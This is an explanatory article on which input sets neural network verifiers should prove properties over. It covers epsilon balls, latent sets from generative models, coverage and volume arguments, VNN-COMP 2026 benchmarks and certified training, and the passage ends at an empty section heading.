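# Which inputs should a neural network be verified on? Epsilon balls, learned input sets and the problem of defining them

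## What a verifier proves, and why it needs a set of inputs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has some property on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that are run, so a test on ten thousand images doesn't establish what the network does on any other image, even one that differs from a tested image by a single pixel. Because a proof also covers the untested inputs in the set, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) presents verification as the remedy for software where errors are intolerable, such as avionics.

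The problem has a standard form. A network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and returns another list, such as one score per class. Whoever wants the guarantee writes a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put it, the task is then to decide whether

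for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

P is called the precondition or input specification, and the inputs that satisfy it make up the input set. A verifier is a program that tries to decide the question. The "if … then" is automatically true wherever P is false, so the value of a proof depends on the input set. The proof holds whatever the network does outside that set, and if the set is empty, every network satisfies every property.

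Verifiers usually work backwards, by hunting for a counterexample: an input x inside the set for which Q(f(x)) fails. There are three possible endings.

- The verifier shows that no counterexample exists. The property then holds on the whole set. The literature labels this result UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", since the hunt has no solution.
- The verifier finds a counterexample and returns it (SAT). Anyone can check the result by running the network on that one input.
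- The verifier runs out of time or gives up. Nobody then knows whether the property holds.

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these programs, gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation only if its counterexample is valid.

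### Bounds and case splits

Most of the networks in this literature use an activation function called ReLU. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values before it, passes the sum on if it is positive (the node is "on") and otherwise outputs zero (the node is "off"). Fixing every node as on or off makes the network a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n nodes can have up to 2^n combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

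Bound propagation avoids the combinations by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each node, layer by layer, from the bounds on the input. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose we need to prove that it stays below 1.5. Each node lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two nodes are never both positive.

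*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes this as giving up precision for efficiency. A more careful version, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains, propagates linear functions instead of plain numbers, so it keeps some of the relations between nodes. In both versions, the network satisfies the property whenever the loose bounds do, but it may also satisfy the property when they don't. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) therefore classes such verifiers as incomplete.

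Branch and bound tightens the loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network above, it can treat the first node being on and being off as separate cases. When the node is on, x lies between 0 and 1, the second node outputs zero, and the sum is at most 1. When it is off, x lies between −1 and 0, the first node outputs zero, and the sum is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

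*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The verifier computes a worst-case margin for the current subproblem, and a positive margin proves the subproblem. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU, creates one subproblem for "on" and one for "off", and repeats until no unproved subproblem remains. A verifier can also split the input set. When a query times out, the procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) halves the widest input range and tries each half. The best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

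### Five measurements and 784 pixels

An input set is easy to write for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the position and motion of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to advise the drone to turn or carry on. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

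Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks, with P written as ranges on the five measurements. Property 3 deals with an intruder straight ahead and closing:

| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of intruder | within 0.06 radians of dead ahead |
| Relative heading of intruder | at least 3.10 radians (almost head-on) |
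| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

Throughout this box, "clear of conflict" must not be the winning advisory. Their verifier, Reluplex, proved it for all 42 networks they checked.

Engineers can write such a set because every input is a physical quantity with a unit, and almost any combination of values inside the ranges is an encounter that could happen. This also makes the failures easy to interpret. Property 8 failed, and the counterexample was a situation where the network disagreed with the old table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the fault was in Q. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and on reflection this behaviour was acceptable.

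Speed is no longer much of an obstacle here either. In 2017 Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove property 1 for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. At VNN-COMP 2026 three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that reads one takes 784 numbers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) applied the same verifier to ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. The mathematics of verification is the same for both, and only P changes. Someone could write a range for each pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but the resulting box contains every greyscale picture of this size. With 256 levels of brightness, there are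 about 10^1888 such pictures, and nearly all of them look like television static.

Narrower ranges do not help much, since the same pixel can be white in one person's 7 and black in another's. Whether an array of pixels is a 7 depends on how the pixels relate to each other, and no known formula captures that. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that writing a proper condition by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the recognition task directly, without a network.

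Real inputs come from a part of the input space usually called the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as the inputs a network will meet in operation, usually a small subset of the whole space, and note that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes the same obstacle in data collection, where verifying a model on all images in a target population requires specifying that population first.

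Verifiers therefore work with a stand-in. The common one is the epsilon ball, the set of all inputs close to one known data point x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ denotes the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the ball contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Like property 3, the ball can be given to a verifier as a list of ranges. The property to verify is local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. If the network assigns class i to x₀, then the score f(x)ᵢ must be greater than f(x)ⱼ for every x in the ball and every other class j. One of the image benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 sets ε to 1/255, a single step of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

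### Networks that generate inputs

The other family of stand-ins comes from generative models, which are networks trained on data to produce new examples like it. They generally use a latent space, whose points are codes that usually have far fewer dimensions than the images. A decoder turns a code into an image, and an encoder turns an image into a code. A region of latent space, called a latent set, can therefore describe the set of images that the decoder produces from the codes in that region. A verifier can work with a latent set by treating the decoder and the network under test as one longer network.

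A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder maps each training image to a small cloud of codes, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that cloud. Training penalises both bad reconstructions and clouds that differ from a simple known distribution, normally a bell curve centred on zero. After training, a user can draw a code from the bell curve and decode it into a new image.

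A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which serves as the decoder, against a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a GAN whose generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of the vehicle. These five numbers control an image of at least 32 by 32 pixels. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph takes extra work.

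A flow model is an invertible network F, so it can encode and decode without loss, and its latent space has as many dimensions as the images. In return it gives the probability density of each image. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, compute it with the change-of-variables formula

p(x) = |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x| · p_B(F⁻¹(x)),

where p_B is the simple density on the codes and the determinant corrects for how much F stretches or squeezes space near x. With a density in hand, a user can define a density level set: all images whose density exceeds a threshold, with the threshold chosen so that the set holds, for example, 99% of the probability.

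All three models learn from a finite sample. Each replaces the undefined data manifold with an exactly defined set, but training doesn't guarantee that this set matches the manifold.

### Three tests for an input set

Let R be the set of inputs that really occur and S the set that the verifier receives. S can leave out some inputs in R and include others that never occur.

Missing inputs are members of R that S leaves out, so a proof over S covers too little. Suppose a verifier proves local robustness in a ball of radius 0.1 around a picture of a 7, and someone then scans the same 7 one pixel further to the left. At the edges of the stroke, some pixels flip from black to white, a change of 1, which is ten times what the ball allows. The shifted picture is still a 7, but the proof does not cover it. Geng and colleagues found that neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images covered 0% of the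 test images. ACAS Xu also has missing inputs, such as an intruder at 1,400 feet in property 3, but an engineer can see that gap in the ranges and write another property to fill it.

Spurious inputs are members of S that never occur, and they make a counterexample uninformative. Abu Zaid and colleagues took a classifier for digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels and checked whether it is always confident when it answers "7" or "8". With every greyscale picture allowed as input, the verifier found a counterexample, but it was noise. The counterexample is correct, but a developer learns almost nothing from it about how the classifier treats handwriting. Automated testing has the same problem. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that an average of 42% of the test inputs that several generation methods produced were invalid. Whether an input is spurious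 depends on who supplies the inputs. Noise is spurious for a machine that only scans envelopes, but not for a public website where anyone can upload a file.

The two errors affect different results. A proof over S covers every real input if S contains all of R, even if S also contains a lot of junk. For every counterexample to be a real failure, S must lie entirely inside R, but it can leave out much of R. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) turns the two concerns into quantities that a program can optimise. It seeks high coverage, which is the share of a data sample that falls inside at least one of the sets, and low volume, which is the product of the ranges in each dimension. Both are rough proxies, because a sample can lack the same inputs as the set, and a set of small volume can still consist mostly of junk.

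The third test is whether a verifier can represent the set and complete the proof. Most verifiers accept conditions built from linear inequalities, and a set that these can't describe has to be approximated. When Abu Zaid and colleagues timed their proofs, one of their two verifiers needed a particular kind of polytope as its starting set. Their density level set was not one, so they used only part of it. The set's description can also be too long. In the standard file format, a robustness query about one image takes a couple of thousand lines, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider it infeasible to write out a whole training set this way because such sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items.

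Size also costs time. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around the same point for five radii:

| Radius | Time to proof (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

Tools have become much faster since, but they still leave some queries about larger networks undecided. The best tool at VNN-COMP 2026 decided 80% of the queries on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with a limit of 100 seconds per query.

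Improving a set on one of these tests can make it fail another. To include the shifted 7, the ball's radius would have to grow from 0.1 to about 1, and the proof becomes impossible long before that. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around any picture contains the uniformly grey one, so the balls around a 7 and a 1 overlap, and no classifier can give the grey picture both labels.

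## Why epsilon balls around data points became the usual choice

The epsilon ball came out of research on fooling image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes how Szegedy and colleagues had discovered that slightly changing a correctly classified picture could make a network misclassify it. On some data sets, the change was too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

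Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to many small input changes adding up. Suppose a node computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The attacker can increase the sum the most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one, each by ε. If the weights have average absolute value m, the sum grows by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, it grows by 0.025 for five inputs and by 3.92 for 784, even though no single pixel changes noticeably. With ε = 0.25, an attack based on this idea raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9%.

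The same paper justifies limiting the change to each pixel by pointing out that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's answer should therefore stay the same when every pixel changes by less than that. This is local robustness in an epsilon ball, but the argument only supports an ε of about 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their ε of 0.25 on MNIST differently, by arguing that the pixels there mostly record "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. One of the 2026 benchmarks allows an ε of 8/255 on colour photographs, which is eight steps of brightness and too large for the file format to justify.

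A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new attacks defeated several defences that had at first looked successful. A verifier can determine whether any adversarial example exists within a given ε of a given picture. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, Tjeng et al. found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test pictures and proved that the rest had none. Researchers thus came to verify networks on the same epsilon balls that attackers were already using.

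### Labels for unlabelled inputs

The ball also solves a problem with the output condition Q. Writing Q requires knowing the right answer for every input in the set. The ACAS Xu engineers could state the right answer as a rule, but for a photograph the right answer is whatever a person would see in it. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore write in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense.

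Verification on epsilon balls assumes that around a given picture there is a region in which people can't tell the pictures apart, so every picture in the region has the same true class. The user sets the size of the region and applies the centre's label to everything inside it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described this method in the context of training, as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

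If every picture in an ε-ball is assumed to have the same label as the picture at its centre, the labels in a data set supply the output property Q for each ball. The assumption is safe at ε = 1/255 and false at ε = 0.5, where the balls around a 7 and a 1 overlap. Between these values, choosing ε requires a judgement about human eyesight that a verifier cannot check.

Some researchers acknowledge that the ball is a compromise. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) say they would ideally prove a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but they consider this set difficult to define in most applications, such as handwritten digit recognition. They therefore "settle for" balls around test images, assuming that anything close to a real image is also reasonable.

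Cordeiro and colleagues describe the most common approach as a union of small regions around the training inputs:

S = B(x₁, ε) ∪ B(x₂, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(x_N, ε).

The union of the balls stands in for the data manifold, on the view that a specification should cover only inputs on the manifold because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour from the network elsewhere. It is a crude substitute, because each ball extends equally in all 784 directions, including many in which no handwriting varies, and the union leaves out most new handwriting.

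### A convenient shape

An epsilon ball in the max norm is a box. For an MNIST image, the box is defined by 1,568 linear inequalities, two per pixel, which verifiers can accept directly as input.

Boxes also make bound propagation cheap. A verifier that uses linear bounds must repeatedly find the smallest value of some linear function a·x + c over the input set. For a ball with centre x₀, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use a closed formula:

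minimum = a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

The formula works because the limits on one pixel do not depend on the other pixels, so every pixel can take its worst value at the same time. For the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 with centre (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the value at the centre is 1.4 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 5, so the minimum is 1.4 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. The subtracted term is the same sum that the attacker exploited above, so for a linear function the attack reaches the guaranteed bound exactly.

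If another inequality cuts off a corner of the box, the pixels can no longer vary independently and the simple formula fails. The usual remedy is a general-purpose optimisation program. Zhou and colleagues instead add the extra inequalities one at a time and use the box formula at each step. In their comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 for a general-purpose program, with similar accuracy. Verifiers can therefore handle less regular sets, but the fast methods still start from a box.

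A verifier can also split a box across one input into two smaller boxes. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists this as a main advantage of splitting on inputs.

### A single score

Balls also give a simple way to grade a network. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball. This is stricter than local robustness, since a network that gives the same wrong label everywhere in a ball is locally robust there, but that picture doesn't count toward certified accuracy. Researchers can compare certified accuracy with ordinary accuracy on the same test pictures and rank networks by both. The ten properties of ACAS Xu don't produce a comparable percentage, because they cover different situations and some matter more than others.

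Qin and colleagues show how to bracket the true figure when a verifier can't decide every case:

share proved ≤ share where the property holds ≤ share where an attack finds no counterexample.

The difference between the two ends shows how much the verifier may be missing. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the property limited how different in meaning the network's answers could be from the true label. The two ends differed by less than 0.9% for every radius up to 6/255.

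If a network has a certified accuracy of 66%, a verifier would probably succeed on about 66% of new pictures from the same source, but no new picture has a proof until somebody runs the verifier on it.

### Input sets at VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of the other seven. Sorted by input set, the 23 look like this:

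| Input set | Benchmarks | Queries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball or box around a data point | 11 | 1,206 | CIFAR-100, traffic signs, electricity loads |
| Ranges on meaningful quantities | 2 | 380 | ACAS Xu, database components |
| State space of a control system | 2 | 92 | Safety certificates, drone stability |
| Output of a generative model | 3 | 153 | Camera images of vehicles, sheared digits |
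| Box around sentence embeddings | 1 | 1,080 | Questions to chatbots |
| Synthetic problems | 3 | 192 | Logic formulas written as networks |
| Mixture of ranges and image problems | 1 | 120 | Harder versions of older benchmarks |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A benchmark on the wear of aircraft parts mostly uses regions around data points but has a few properties with fixed ranges. MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor scenes, has a separate range for each pixel, computed by simulating small camera movements. One of the two control benchmarks covers an entire bounded state space, and the other covers rings within it.

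Just under half of the benchmarks use sets around a data point. These sets dominate for images, which appear in nine of the eleven benchmarks in the first row. The three generative-model benchmarks also involve images, but their input sets are ranges of latent codes, in some cases together with physical quantities.

A competition's benchmarks have to suit the tools, and they don't measure what industry needs. In the vision transformer benchmark, for example, the designers removed pictures on which an attack succeeded and pictures that a simple verifier could already handle. So the count shows which problems researchers can currently state and have some hope of solving.

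### Why images need a small epsilon

The size of the input set and its number of dimensions largely determine how much computation a proof takes. Splitting the problem on inputs scales very differently from splitting it on neurons as the number of input dimensions grows.

Suppose a verifier halves the range of every input four times, splitting it into 16 pieces. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so this gives 16⁵ = 2²⁰ boxes, about a million, which a modern graphics processor can handle. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so it gives 16⁷⁸⁴ = 2³¹³⁶ boxes, a number with 945 digits. Even halving each pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

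A real verifier doesn't cut so uniformly, and it stops splitting a box once it has proved the property for that box. But each cut also achieves less for images. In the formula for the minimum, the subtracted term is a sum with one contribution per input. If all the weights have the same size, halving one of five ranges shrinks that term by 10%, while halving one of 784 shrinks it by only 0.06%.

Published results are consistent with this arithmetic. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that input splitting is highly effective on small problems with few inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls it intractable for image classification. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

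When a verifier splits on neurons, the number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable, and only indirectly on the number of pixels. Tjeng and colleagues call a ReLU stable if its bounds show that it is on for every input in the set or off for every input in the set. The verifier only has to split the unstable ones, which may be on for some inputs and off for others.

With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which can still be too many to check. Zhou and colleagues give an example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. A smaller ε narrows the range of values at each node, so fewer ranges straddle zero and fewer neurons are unstable. It also tightens the bounds on the output, so the verifier can settle many cases early.

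Tjeng and colleagues measured how much their verifier gained from the ball being small. They kept the same balls, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, but computed the bounds on the neurons as if each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1. The looser bounds alone raised the average time for the main search from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of cases from about 2 to 650.

Enlarging the ball can make verification just as difficult. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tested a network that takes a power grid as input. The verifier proved the property for 54.5% of the grid's nodes at ε = 0.02, for 2.2% at 0.05 and for none at 0.1. Verification time rose from 5.1 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 72.7 seconds at 0.1, as more neurons became unstable. The success rate may have fallen because the bounds became looser, because a larger ball is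 more likely to contain a real counterexample, or both. These figures do not distinguish between the two causes.

### Training networks to be provable

One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a training method that leaves more neurons stable, so the verifier has fewer cases to search. Certified training is more direct. It computes an upper bound on the network's worst error in the ball around each training picture and adjusts the network to lower that bound.

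Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark on certified training to the 2026 competition, trained six networks this way. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The second data set, TinyImageNet, contains colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
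|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

It is unclear which network is more robust at 2/255, because the verifier reached its time limit on some pictures. The normal network appears more robust than the wide one, but if every unsolved picture turned out to be robust, the normal network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%.

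The networks trained for 8/255 have fewer unsolved pictures despite the larger ball. Kaulen trained separate networks for each radius, so this doesn't mean that larger balls are easier to verify. The networks trained for 8/255 are easier to verify but far less accurate, misclassifying more than four in ten unperturbed photographs.

The verifier failed to solve 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. It spent 1,000 seconds on each of these, or about 35 days of running time in total. Kaulen calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck for further progress on such networks.

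### One proof per data point

Verification time also grows with the number of data points, since a union of N balls requires N separate proofs. VNN-COMP normally limits each benchmark to six hours in total, and its CIFAR-100 benchmark samples 100 test images for each of two networks.

Verifying balls around a whole training set takes much longer. Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds per picture on their MNIST network. At that rate, verifying balls around all 60,000 MNIST training pictures would take about 59 hours, and 100 million pictures would take about 11 years. Many machines can share the work, and newer verifiers are faster, but larger networks take longer per picture. Each additional proof covers only near-copies of one picture.

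## What a proof over epsilon balls leaves out

Geng and colleagues found that even proofs of local robustness in the balls around all 60,000 MNIST training pictures would cover 0% of the test pictures. For each digit, they measured the max-norm distance between every pair of pictures with that label. Even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest ε in their benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2021. A ball of that size around one 7 therefore contains no other 7 from the data set. Two pictures can be far apart in this norm because one writer's stroke crosses a single pixel that the other's misses.

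A larger ball doesn't help when an adversarial example is closer to the ball's center than the next real picture is. Geng et al. show a test picture of a 1 and the training picture nearest to it. The network classifies an altered version of the training picture, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. The test picture is much farther away. A proof around the training picture requires ε to be less than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but covering the test picture requires ε to be at least the distance to the test picture. No ε satisfies both here, because the adversarial example is closer.

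The 0% therefore depends on the network as well as the data, since training for robustness can increase a. It also depends on the number of inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-dimensional map of head-on encounters for ACAS Xu, with an irregular region where the right advisory is "weak left". Balls around three points in that region covered 4.23% of it. That is low for such a simple problem, but it is a larger share than 60,000 balls cover on MNIST.

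### How many balls would be enough

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how many balls it takes to cover a data manifold. They assume that each class's inputs lie exactly on a smooth k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. For MNIST, d is 784, and k would be the number of independent ways handwriting varies, such as in slant and thickness. Their covering results use ordinary straight-line distance, so the balls are round rather than box-shaped.

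The simplest surface is a flat patch with sides of length L. Place the centres of the balls on a regular grid with spacing Δ. The points farthest from any centre are in the middle of the grid cells, at a distance of √k·Δ/2. Balls of radius δ cover the patch if this distance is at most δ, so the widest possible spacing is 2δ/√k, and the number of balls is about

N = (√k · L / 2δ)ᵏ.

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives 50 balls for k = 2, about 175,000 for k = 5 and about 10¹² for k = 10. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, which helps with images, but the count grows exponentially with k. More efficient arrangements need fewer balls than a grid, but the number still grows in proportion to (L/δ)ᵏ. Real training data are spaced less evenly than a grid and leave gaps.

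These balls cover only the real inputs themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also consider an attacker who can start from any real input, including one that nobody has recorded, and move it by up to ε. To withstand this attacker, the network must be right throughout a tube that contains every point within ε of the surface. They compare two volumes. N balls have at most N times the volume of one ball, and the tube has at least the volume of the surface multiplied by that of a (d−k)-dimensional ball. Dividing one by the other gives

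share of the tube covered ≤ N · π^(k/2) · [Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · εᵏ / V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface and Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. The bound holds if ε is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself. For a fixed number of balls, the share falls to zero as d−k grows.

For a flat patch with k = 10 in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST pictures, and a grid just dense enough for its balls to cover the patch, the formula gives at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. The balls would contain every real input but only about three billionths of the tube. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that during training, an attack that searches only the balls around training pictures can't reach most of the places where a real attacker could find an adversarial example.

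The shape of the balls is part of the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The region closest to a training point can extend much farther from the surface than a ball does. For two parallel flat k-dimensional patches, one per class, a method that guarantees correct labels only inside balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier to be correct throughout the tube, or 32 times as many when k = 10.

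The theory explains why coverage is so hard, but it doesn't predict a number for MNIST, because nobody knows k for handwriting and real pictures may not lie on a smooth surface. The figure of three billionths also overstates the problem for milder attacks. In 774 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its edge, and only 0.9⁷⁷⁴, or about 10⁻³⁵, of it lies within 90% of the radius. The figure therefore describes changes that use nearly all of ε, and a picture that an attacker moves only slightly off the surface is much more likely to land in a ball.

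### Volume and coverage

A similar calculation compares a ball with the space of all pictures. If each of the 784 pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, the pictures fill a cube with a volume of 1. A max-norm ball of radius 0.1 is a box with sides of 0.2, so it fills at most

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the cube. It fills less if some pixels of the centre are nearly black or white, because the cube's edge then cuts the box off. Even without any overlap, 60,000 such balls would fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³.

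These numbers are correct, but they are a poor measure of the proofs' value. Nearly all images in the cube look like static, and nobody needs a guarantee for those. The set of all images whose top left pixel is brighter than 0.5 fills half of the cube, yet it contains no MNIST digit, because MNIST digits are surrounded by a black border. Conversely, if real handwriting lies on a surface with fewer than 784 dimensions, then the set of all real handwriting, which would be a perfect input set, has zero volume, less than a single epsilon ball.

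What matters is the probability that a new input falls inside the set:

coverage(S) = P(x ∈ S), where x is a new input from the source that the network will serve.

Anyone can estimate the coverage of S by collecting inputs that weren't used to build S and counting how many fall inside it. If none of 10,000 independent test inputs do, the true coverage is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The estimate is only valid if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the network receives in use.

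### When the true class changes inside the ball

Increasing ε adds spurious inputs to the ball long before it adds much new handwriting. A typical image in the ball is the central image with each pixel brightened or darkened by a different random amount, so it looks like the original plus static. This static is invisible at ε = 1/255, but at ε = 0.4 it is obvious and no working scanner would produce it.

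A large ball can also contain images whose true class differs from the original image's. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples, which show that the network is too sensitive, from invariance-based ones, in which the true class changes but the network's answer doesn't. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3.

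To test how often this can happen within a ball, they altered MNIST test pictures by no more than a fixed ε. For each picture, an automated method searched for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

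| ε | Method | Share of pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The people weren't simply confused by digits: all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered pictures.

Tramèr et al. then gave these pictures to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but matched the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, which are deliberately difficult, it agreed with people 12% of the time, so that figure isn't an estimate of everyday accuracy. But certified accuracy is supposed to hold for the worst picture in each ball, and in many balls the required answer was wrong for that picture. The proof is mathematically sound, so the mistake is in the output condition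 Q.

This mistake also affects networks that behave well. If a network correctly switches from "3" to "5" inside the ball, the verifier returns a counterexample, and a developer may retrain the network to remove it. On the automated examples at ε = 0.3 that had changed class, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to be robust at that radius never did.

No single ε covers every harmless variation of a picture while excluding pictures of other classes. The smallest change that alters the class of a picture x has a size ε*(x), which differs from picture to picture. A ball around x with a smaller radius leaves out large but harmless changes, such as a shift by one pixel, and a ball with a larger radius contains pictures of another class. A better measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to all members of its own class than to any member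 of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because the measure would let one classify any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

For photographs, the evidence concerns larger radii than most benchmarks use. Tramèr et al. cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. The largest radius in the certified-training experiments above was 8/255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, apart from a handful of noisy examples, pictures of different classes in several standard data sets were separated by three to seven times the usual ε. This suggests that a ball of ordinary size rarely reaches a naturally occurring picture of another class. The human experiments are consistent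 with this, since Tramèr and colleagues constructed pictures that weren't in any data set.

Even a small ball can have the wrong label, because it takes its label from its centre. Geng and colleagues found MNIST test pictures whose official labels look wrong to a person, including one labelled 7 that resembles a 1. A verifier would require the network to answer "7" throughout the ball around that picture.

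### Changing the shape and position of the regions

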